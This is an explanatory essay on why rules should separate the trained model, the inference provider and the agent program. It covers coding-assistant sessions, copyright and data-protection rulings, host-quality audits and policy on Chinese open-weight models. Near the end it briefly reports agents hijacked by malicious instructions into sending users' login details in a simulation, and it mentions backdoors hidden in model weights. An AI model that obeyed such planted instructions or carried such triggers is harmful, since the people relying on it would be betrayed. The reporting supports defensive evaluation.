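# Why "AI" is a poor umbrella term in rules: the trained model, the inference provider and the client-side agent

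## What happens when someone "uses AI"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for computer systems that answer questions, write text, draw pictures or produce working software on request. The term appears in statutes, licences, workplace policies and the contribution rules of volunteer software projects, many of which do not specify anything narrower.

When someone puts a question to a chatbot or tells a coding assistant to repair a program, at least three separable parts are involved. The trained model is a large set of numbers, kept in files, together with a description of how to calculate with them. The inference provider is whoever runs that model on its own machines and answers requests over a network. The client-side agent, or agent program, is ordinary software on the user's side that gathers material, sends it to the model and carries out the actions the model returns. One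 company can supply all three, or each can come from a different supplier. Lucas Nussbaum's message *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), part of a debate in the free-software project Debian, lists the same parts but defends "AI" as the better word because it covers them all.

Specialists use "agent" in different ways. Nussbaum meant the program on the developer's own machine. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding assistants, defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is everything except the model. The harness is therefore the agent program, which Nussbaum called the agent.

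The models behind today's assistants are neural networks, long chains of calculations that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, has the network predict pieces of text from a huge collection, and adjusts the weights slightly so that later predictions are closer to the actual text. The developer then saves the weights to files, which anyone who has them can copy. The weights are "just numbers", as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) puts it, so separate software has to carry out the calculations.

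Inference means running a trained model on an input, called the prompt, to get an output. It does not change the model's weights. An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and receives replies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a set of rules and protocols for connecting AI systems with other software. If two companies' servers accept the same format, a user can switch between them by changing an address and a password. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and offer access only through an API or a chat window.

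### One request, from the keyboard to the edited file

Suppose a programmer starts Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding assistant, in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this program as the layer around the model, supplying its tools and managing what information it receives.

**The program gathers information.** It runs with the programmer's access rights, so it can read the project's files and recent change history and run any command the programmer could. It also loads a file of standing instructions, if the project has one. Nothing from the project needs to have left the laptop yet. Anthropic writes the program and can change it with an update. The programmer can change its behaviour through settings and the instructions file, and can stop it by pressing a key.

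**The program builds a prompt.** The programmer typed four words, but the prompt is far longer. It holds instructions written by the vendor, descriptions of the available tools, the project's standing instructions, the four words, and the contents of whatever files the program has opened. The programmer never sees some of this. For example, if the assistant credits itself as co-author of a change, it may be following an instruction that Claude Code adds to the conversation automatically. The programmer can turn that instruction off, but has to know it exists.

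**The prompt crosses the network.** The program sends it through an API to Anthropic's servers. Encryption stops the operators of the networks in between from reading it, but Anthropic can read it, so the programmer depends on Anthropic's terms. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if the customer allows it to use the data to improve its models. The standard period for business customers is 30 days, and some can arrange for no retention. However, Anthropic's *Zero data retention* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that require retention by default. If a customer's organisation is not allowed to use such a model, Anthropic's server rejects the request regardless of the settings on the laptop.

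**The servers run the model.** The service consists of machines in a data centre that hold the model's weights in memory, perform the calculation and produce text. The model's files keep no record of the request, although the company running them may. The provider can put a filter in front of the model, replace the model with another, or stop serving one customer or all of them. A replacement model can keep the old name. Mistral AI, a French developer that also runs such a service, offers both fixed version numbers and an alias ending in "latest", according to its *Configuration*. A customer who uses the alias lets Mistral choose the version.

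**Text comes back, and the program acts on it.** The text may be a final answer. In the middle of a repair, it is more often a request to use a tool, for example to run the tests, open a file or replace some lines. The model cannot do these things itself. The program reads the request and either carries it out or rejects it.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces such a session with Qwen Code, another coding assistant. The model's first output led the program to run a failing test. The program sent back the result, and the model's next output was a request for the relevant source files. The program opened them and sent their contents, received a correction, applied it and ran the tests again until they passed. With each request, it resent the whole history, including all earlier outputs and file contents. The programmer experiences this as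 using AI once, but the program makes a series of separate requests, and the server receives the text of each file that the program opens for the model.

How much the programmer supervises depends on the program. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program needs the programmer's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. In its automatic mode, now the default for terminal sessions, a classifier (software that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions in the background instead and blocks the risky ones. The program saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can undo a bad edit, but not a command that has changed a remote database.

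The session that Ben Sghaier and colleagues reproduce ends with a notice that the agent program had updated itself, without any action by the user. The same researchers held the model constant and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure and bill usage), with no statistically significant rise in the share of bugs fixed. They also report that users who notice a decline after an update regularly blame the model. The study tested one program on a modest number of tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other programs, but it shows that an assistant can change noticeably while the model's weights stay the same.

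### Three ways to put the parts together

In the session with Claude Code, Anthropic trained the model, ran the servers and wrote the program. The program is closed source, as Willison noted in *mistralai/mistral-vibe* (2025), so outsiders have no licence to adapt it and publish their own version. Anthropic is among those who receive the data, can change the assistant's behaviour and can cut it off. Most people probably picture this arrangement when they hear "AI", which makes the single word seem adequate.

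Even here, a change of settings can divide the parts between companies. A business can set Claude Code to send prompts to Amazon's or Google's cloud. By default, the program then stops sending usage statistics and error reports to Anthropic. It still sends Anthropic the host name of any web page it is about to fetch, to be checked against a list of unsafe sites, unless the user switches the check off. Customers can also reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud service, but those requests run on Anthropic's infrastructure. In the web version of Claude Code, the program itself runs on Anthropic's machines and works on a copy of the project there, so "client-side" describes its role in the exchange rather than its location.

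The second arrangement splits the parts between organisations from the start. In December 2025 Mistral AI released an agent program called Vibe under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone alter and redistribute it, and offered the weights of a new model, Devstral 2, for download (*Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI*, 2025). Few individuals can run Devstral 2 at home, because it needs at least four data-centre graphics processors, but anyone without that hardware can rent access from Mistral or another company. Mistral AI's *API keys and profiles* gives the few lines of settings that connect Vibe to Devstral 2 through OpenRouter, an intermediary that sells access to many developers' models.

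Here the prompts go to OpenRouter and whichever host it uses. Mistral, which trained the model and wrote the program, receives them only if OpenRouter passes them on to Mistral's own servers. By default, Vibe sends Mistral anonymous usage and error data, but no prompts. The programmer can rewrite the program. OpenRouter can stop offering the model at any time, but Mistral cannot withdraw it, because a developer cannot take back weights it has published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight releases.

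Nussbaum used the same two products as his example in February 2026, but the details have changed since. Mistral AI's *Devstral 2* marks the model as deprecated from 22 May 2026 and recommends Mistral Medium 3.5 instead. Deprecation means that the company advises against building anything new on the model. Mistral's current settings example connects Vibe to Mistral Large 4 through OpenRouter. Mistral now also offers GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers, which makes Mistral a third party running another company's model.

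Large companies combine parts in the same way. In July 2026 GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, offered the model Kimi K2.7 Code in its Copilot assistant. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained the model and published its weights. GitHub and Microsoft run it on servers in the United States, add GitHub's own content filters, and send none of the customers' prompts to Moonshot. A customer would have to ask GitHub or Microsoft where the data goes and Moonshot how the model was trained.

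In the third arrangement, the model, the inference software and the agent all run on the user's own machine. Mistral AI's *Using offline models* recommends two models for this, Devstral Small 2 and the larger Mistral Small 4. The user downloads the weights and starts the inference software, which loads them and waits for requests at an address on the same computer. Vibe then sends its prompts to that address in the same format it would use for a remote server. Devstral Small 2 can run on a high-end gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory if the user accepts less precise weights and a limit on how much text the model can take in at once. If the user turns off usage reporting and update checks, Vibe contacts no outside service unless the user has connected tools that do.

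Inference still happens in this arrangement, but there is no inference provider to receive the prompts, replace the model or close the account. The model files can also outlast the service. Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 2* (2025) lists the model as deprecated on 27 February 2026, but Mistral still recommends it to people who run models themselves.

For this independence, the user has to supply the hardware and usually accept a weaker model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Most models that fit on a single graphics card are not the strongest open-weight ones.

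The three arrangements can look identical to the programmer, who types a sentence into a terminal, waits and sees a changed file. But a rule that says "AI must not keep copies of users' code" would affect them differently. With Claude Code, it would fall on Anthropic. With Vibe and Devstral 2, it would fall on OpenRouter and the host behind it. Mistral made both the model and the program, but it would have to obey the rule only when it was also that host. On the self-contained machine, the only copies are in the programmer's own folders. Many legal texts use the term "AI system" instead, meaning roughly a model plus whatever makes it usable, but Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found the boundary between model and system unclear across the regulations and standards they reviewed. A rule that just says "AI" therefore leaves unclear whether it governs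 the file of weights, the service that runs it or the program that acts on the answers, and who has to obey it.

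## The trained model: what belongs to it and what does not

Someone who downloads Devstral 2 receives files of weights and a few smaller files that specify how to compute with them. When a rule attaches duties to "the model", it matters whether the term covers anything else, and companies use it loosely. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" for GPT-4. Anthropic made the same switch between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

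### Where the edges are

Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly the weights. They define architecture as "the computational specification necessary to use [the parameters] for inference", which means the exact operations and connections rather than a family name such as "transformer".

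They started from a 2024 description by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that has widened its notion of a model since 2019. From it they drew three tests: the system needs the item to make inferences, training changes it, and it usually stays fixed after release. They then reduced these to two tests, whether the item is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Architecture fails the second test, but they included it because weights cannot produce any output without it. The definition covers only neural networks, and they expect it to remain usable for five to ten years.

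| Item | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training produces them |
| Exact architecture | Yes | The weights are useless without it |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | It holds trained numbers and works only when attached to a model |
| System prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) | No | It is text that the model receives as input |
| Retrieved documents | No | They are data that the system fetches while running |
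| Activations | No | They are intermediate results that disappear after the calculation |
| Input and output filters | Sometimes | Some contain trained parameters and others are hand-written rules |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so a common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Suppose one table of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The method trains two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the software then computes with W + BA. The adapter has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. It does nothing without W, so the two together count as one model. If different companies trained them, a rule addressed to "the developer of the model" could refer to either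 company.

The system prompt is not part of the trained model, although a new paragraph in it may change an assistant's behaviour more than an adapter does. Excluding it is acceptable if the definition only has to identify the model, but works badly if a regulator treats an unchanged model as evidence that the product behaves as before.

Whether filters belong to the model is the least settled question. Sun and colleagues say that a trained filter may be part of a model, but in discussing EU law they call output filters system-level components. Under their rule for grouping trained parts, parts belong to one model if they produce a single inference together and cannot perform it separately. This suggests that a trained filter is better described as a second model inside the same system, because it can assess a text regardless of which model produced it.

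They also place the training data within the "scope" of the model, because it shaped the weights. The data cannot be a component in the ordinary sense, since people download weights without receiving any of it. The claim makes more sense as a way of sorting complaints into those about the model, such as objections to its training data, and those about the system, such as objections to a document fetched during a conversation.

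### A compressed copy and a product with several models

People who run models on their own hardware often use compressed, or quantised, copies. A model with 24 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 48 gigabytes. Rounding every weight to 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, shrinks the file to about 12 gigabytes plus some scaling factors. This changes almost every weight, and nobody trained the new values directly.

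The compressed copy is clearly a model, since its numbers derive from training and it performs inference. The definition does not settle whether it is the same model as the original. Sun and colleagues leave questions of identity open, including whether changing the architecture's fixed mathematical functions creates a new model when the weights stay the same. They also doubt that the computation spent on a change is a good measure, because fine-tuning that takes little computation can remove a model's safeguards.

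Whether a compressed copy counts as the same model as the original probably has to depend on the purpose of the rule. Both copies come from the same training data, so a duty to disclose that data can carry over. Safety test results should not carry over automatically, because rounding the model's weights can change its outputs. A ban that identified the original by a digital fingerprint of its files would miss the compressed copy.

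OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as one product containing a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. Under the grouping rule, the fast and reasoning models count as two models because each can answer a question alone, and a trained router would be a third. A mixture-of-experts model also uses routing, but within a single network, where a trained switch sends each piece of text through a few of many internal blocks. Sun and colleagues count the whole network as one model because the blocks were not designed to work separately.

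A customer of a product that routes requests among several models may see one name and never learn which model answered. If a law required a summary of the training data for "the model", the company would have to provide one for each model. Someone with a complaint about a particular answer can more easily address it to whoever runs the product.

### Concerns that start with the weights

Some concerns are about the model itself, regardless of who runs it. Inference providers and makers of agent programs cannot change what the developer trained it on. If the model has memorised a passage, every copy of its weights contains that passage. Training also determines much of what a model can do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software, although later fine-tuning and tools can extend this.

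A developer cannot take back published weights, so a duty to test for dangerous abilities or memorised text is most useful before release. With a closed model, the developer can still withdraw or replace the copies on its own and its business partners' servers.

### Does the model contain a copy of the work?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives each correct token in a 50-token song lyric a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole lyric in about 60% of attempts, since 0.99 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.6. At 0.9 per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%. In either case, nobody could find the lyric written in the model's files. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, note that copyright law has not previously had to decide whether information of this kind is a copy.

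Two courts faced the question in the same month and reached opposite results. The English High Court decided *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November. The picture agency Getty had sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because, as Tobitt (2025) reported, there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. That left a claim about the finished model. UK law restricts the import of an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the model's weights were one because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

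In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy. On the evidence, the weights had never contained one (Adde, 2026). The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed the model stored its pictures and relied instead on how the weights were created. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about memorisation, because the parties did not dispute whether Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs.

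According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the judge also held that the weights were imported when they were offered for download in the UK and people there downloaded them. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, observes that the weights behind the web version stay on servers abroad, so using it presumably imports nothing. If Getty won on appeal, Stability could then offer British users the same model through a website but not as a file.

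Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software more generally. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

The German ruling came on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known songs. It argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. According to Chambers, OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts.

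The Munich Regional Court sided with GEMA, holding that memorising the lyrics in the model was one act of reproduction and delivering them to a user was another (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court applied that exception to assembling the training material but not to training the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

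The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts asked whether the model contained a copy. The Munich court treated the fact that ChatGPT could output the lyrics as proof that the model contained them. The English court had no such claim before it. There is still disagreement about how much a model's ability to regenerate a work proves. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the text-and-data-mining exception by treating incidental memorisation as infringement.

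The same Munich chamber kept to its view in 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Conventus Law reports that the court prohibited four separate acts: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and reproducing and communicating the songs through its outputs. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings. Those formats also discard part of the original, yet nobody doubts that an MP3 is a copy. But an MP3 player produces the same song every time, while a model's output depends on the prompt and often on chance, so the comparison fits the lyric that appears in 60% of attempts much better than the one that appears once in 200.

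Lemley and Cooper expect US courts applying current law to draw roughly this kind of line and find that a model contains a copy of a work only where extracting the work is straightforward. One model could then contain copies of some works in its training data and not of others. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in some of the US cases, including one against Stability AI.

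A court using such a test would also have to decide whether to apply it to the service or to the weights. An inference provider's filter can hide the lyrics from users without changing the weights, so it may be enough if the court tests the service. If the court tests the weights, the developer has to alter or withdraw the model. The Munich court's separate finding on memorisation supports testing the weights. Testing the weights is also the only option that protects a songwriter against people who have downloaded a model and run it without the filter.

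Sometimes the disputed text was never in the model. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over summaries of its news articles in the Gemini chatbot, and the case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, a non-binding opinion, Szpunar (2026) advised the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles. The opinion focuses on the chatbot's live retrieval of articles from the web, which may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. If the opinion is right about the facts, removing the articles from Google's training data would not have helped the publisher.

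### Does the model hold personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that relates to them, including rights to see it and have it corrected or erased. If a model's weights contain such information, anyone who stores the model may have duties under the GDPR even before using it.

The data protection authority of Hamburg rejected that view in its *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). It reasoned that a model breaks names and sentences into tokens and keeps only mathematical relations between them, which do not identify anyone. It concluded that storing a model is not processing of personal data, and that a person's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the surrounding system. Under this approach, training on personal data still has to be lawful, but a developer's violation during training does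 not make it unlawful for another organisation to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a less categorical position in its *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, through queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

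If a model passes, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation unless that involves other personal data. If it fails, an organisation that adopts another company's model has to check how the developer obtained the data. The Board also accepts that an authority may in some cases order the deletion of the model itself.

Hamburg's argument from the form of storage is hard to reconcile with models that return long passages verbatim, since splitting a lyric into tokens did not stop a model from reproducing it. The Board's test avoids this problem because it depends on what someone can extract from the model. Its threshold also appears stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright. A private address that appears once in 200 attempts may not be straightforward to extract, but the person who lives there could reasonably argue that the likelihood of extraction is more than insignificant.

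In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it saw no proper legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI added explanations and ways for people to exercise their rights. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training. Although the complaint concerned training, the restriction applied to the service, so the data may have stayed in the model.

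OpenAI controlled both the chatbot and the model's training. If a small Italian company had instead offered a chatbot built on another developer's open-weight model, the authority could have shut down the chatbot, but the company could not have changed the developer's training data, and the same weights would have remained available elsewhere.

A US settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, restricted access to its database of faceprints, the numerical descriptions its software uses to match faces. Clearview could still sell the recognition algorithm without the database. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Europe, where regulators objected to the whole process, starting with the collection of photographs. The US settlement prevents many searches for particular people, but it does not address a complaint that Clearview should not have trained on their photographs.

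### The objection that a model does nothing until someone runs it

A file of weights on a disk produces no text and takes no actions. Under the definitions of Sun and colleagues, only a system, not a model alone, can receive input from the world or affect it. A critic can reasonably conclude that a law aimed at models regulates an inert object and misses the events that cause harm.

In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in that model. The court looked instead at what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the configuration of safety limits. The developers have appealed. A rule that addressed only the model's maker would not have covered the developers, who steered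 the chatbot towards this material and charged for it.

Some wrongs are complete before the public uses the model. A developer that copies a photographer's work for training has copied it whether or not anyone later asks for a picture. The Munich court considers storing memorised lyrics a further infringement, and the Board considers that a model can hold personal data even when nobody is querying it. If the weights are public, the people running the model may also be too numerous or too private for a regulator to find, whereas the developer is usually known.

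As the critic can point out, the evidence even in these cases comes from running the model. GEMA relied on what ChatGPT returned when someone asked for the lyrics, and the Board's test refers to queries. But a developer can run the same queries privately before release, while it cannot test every system prompt, tool and user in advance. The critic's objection is therefore strongest where harm depends on those additions, as it did with AlienChat, and weak where the complaint is about the training data or what ordinary questioning can extract from the weights.

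## The inference provider: who runs the model and what that changes

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, and many other companies run them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) reports that at least 16 inference providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. A customer who uses the model through Amazon sends prompts to Amazon, and DeepSeek may not know that the customer exists.

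Many inference providers rent their machines from a data centre, which supplies chips, electricity and a network connection but does not choose the model or its settings. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested a DeepSeek model in April 2026, it ran the weights itself on graphics processors in the cloud, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The cloud company supplied the machines, but CAISI's staff decided what ran on them, so CAISI had no outside inference provider. Someone who runs a model on a home computer has none either. Amazon rents out bare machines and also sells access to models that it runs. The EU AI Act uses "provider" in another sense and has no separate role for a company that only runs someone else's model.

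A rule can apply to only one of these businesses. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips outside China, which affects the companies that rent out the machines. American inference providers can still use the same chips to run Chinese models for their own customers. Bresnick considers this a contradiction in US policy, because American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread.

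### What the provider sees and decides

The provider receives the full text of every request, including any source files the agent program adds. It also makes decisions the customer may never hear about.

| The provider decides | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Model version | The same name may lead to a different model next month |
| Numerical precision | Rounded weights are cheaper to run but can give different answers |
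| Sampling settings | A low "temperature" makes the software pick the likeliest token more often, so answers vary less |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the customer did not write can steer the answer |
| Filters | Some requests or answers never get through |
| Maximum input length | The service may reject or cut off a long document |
| Logging, retention and location | These settle who can read the prompts later, and which government can demand them |
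| Price and continued service | The provider can charge more, drop the model or close an account |

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using. They would also specify the provider, interface, input limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Their data come from AI Ping, a service that listed 29 providers at the end of 2025. Prices for a given model tended to stay close to the developer's own price, while speed, input limits and error handling varied more, so customers learn little about these differences by comparing prices.

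Li and colleagues got about 90% more output per second from DeepSeek-V3.2 by choosing among hosts than by using the developer's own service. They work for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of host matters, and they did not test whether the answers were equally good.

### Testing the same model on different hosts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave customers a way to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The difficulty is that a model usually gives two different answers to the same question, so a single odd answer proves nothing. They therefore compared samples of answers. One sample came from the provider and the other from a reference copy of the published weights. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which the two texts agree. The distance between the sources is then

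(average agreement of two reference answers) + (average agreement of two provider answers) − 2 × (average agreement of one of each).

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20% of positions on average, as do two provider answers, but a reference answer and a provider answer agree at only 16%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.08. If the provider runs the same model in the same way, all three averages should be equal and the distance close to zero. An auditor can test whether chance could explain a larger distance by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and checking how often the shuffled samples are as far apart.

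In the summer of 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. The endpoints came from nine providers and served four of Meta's Llama models. Each task had 20 or 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt. To pass, an endpoint only had to match Meta's weights at either full precision or the common 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 failed. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that affect the output. Together.ai mentioned compressed weights, and Fireworks mentioned semantic caching, reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one.

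Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one task, the outputs of its Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai and states that no audited provider knew of the results before publication.

A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't show that they are worse. On programming tasks, the distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. The audit is also more than two years old and covers models that few people would choose now. Later work suggests that the problem persists with newer models, although estimates of its size vary.

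In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The fastest produced 2,988 tokens per second and the slowest 248. Prices ranged from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best endpoint answered 51.0% of the questions correctly and the worst 41.5%. Numerical precision accounted for much of this gap, as the six endpoints that used 8-bit numbers scored nine points lower on average than the thirteen that used 16-bit numbers. The exact size of the largest AIME gap is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives it as 12.5 points and the results table as 9.5.

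*Token Arena* is hard to reconcile with *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which found that compressed models generally scored about as well as the originals. That study also included mathematics, so the type of test does not fully explain the disagreement. The models, the compression method or the difficulty of the questions may account for it. Compression sometimes lowers accuracy and sometimes has no effect that a benchmark can detect.

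Other tests can tell hosts apart even when their benchmark scores are similar. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of hosts that declared different precisions for the same model, using only the visible text of the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 1.00 for a Qwen model, 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.67 for DeepSeek V3.2. The hosts in each pair may have differed in other ways too, so the scores do not isolate the effect of precision.

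Unofficial resellers create a related problem for closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinguishable from those of the official service. Customers cannot download GPT-5's weights and run their own copy for comparison, so they have to trust OpenAI's service as the standard.

### When the developer checks the hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also runs them for paying customers. In 2025 it found Kimi K2's performance "inconsistent across API vendors" and released a test called K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool requests with those from Moonshot's own service. If a request is missing or malformed, the agent program does not open the file or run the command.

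Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from 15 November 2025 for the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model made 1,958 tool requests through Moonshot's standard service and 1,703 through Fireworks, which is 13% fewer. Every request had a valid format, so the difference was in the number of requests. The model made 1,984 requests through Moonshot's faster version, so small variations are normal.

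Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks with a later model, K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings. Further tests by Moonshot showed a widespread gap between other hosts and its own service. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so its comparisons warrant some care, but it has published most of the checks for others to run.

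The host is not always at fault. The developers of vLLM, free software that many providers use to run models, investigated failed tool requests from Kimi K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of the model with an updated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. The template comes with the model, so a host that downloaded Kimi K2 before the update could have had problems while running exactly the files Moonshot published. A rule that made inference providers answer for every drop in quality would sometimes penalise the wrong company.

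When CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in its set-up before relying on its own results.

### What "Chinese AI" can refer to

In early 2025, governments began to restrict DeepSeek, a name that covered several things. DeepSeek's chat app sends conversations to the company's servers in China. Its API lets other companies build the service into their own products, so people may use it without seeing DeepSeek's name. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that anyone can also run the R1 model's weights on any server, and that American cloud companies were already doing so.

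The usual worries do not apply equally to all of these.

| Worry | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's API | The same weights on American servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek receives the prompts | Yes | Yes | No, unless the host passes them on |
| China can order whoever holds the prompts to hand them over | Yes | Yes | It has no comparable hold over an American host |
| China or DeepSeek can cut off access | Yes | Yes | Only to future models |
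| Slanted answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the host corrects them |
| Hidden flaws in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Data and legal compulsion** depend mostly on who runs the model. Even critics of Chinese models accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China acknowledged this in a report published on 20 November 2026 about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

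Running a model on American servers would not prevent attackers, wherever they are, from hijacking an agent program that the model controls. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that tried to divert them from the user's task. Some sent users' login details to the attacker, though only in a simulation.

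China's government could also order a developer to stop releasing models abroad. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting access to its most advanced models, though such a restriction would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

Slanted answers come largely from the model's weights. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. On one set of questions, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's app and servers cannot have caused the difference. NIST reports that in a later test with more questions,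 Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

CAISI has a government mandate to assess what it calls adversary AI, and the commerce secretary used its results to argue for American models. But the weights are public, so other researchers can run their own tests. A host could try to correct the slant with instructions or further training, but moving the servers to another country would not be enough.

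Hidden flaws in a model's weights also remain no matter who runs it. War on the Rocks describes backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a particular input triggers harmful behavior, and which ordinary tests are unlikely to find. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That could be a side effect of training rather than sabotage, but the security risk to a company that uses the code is the same.

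### What the bans and bills cover

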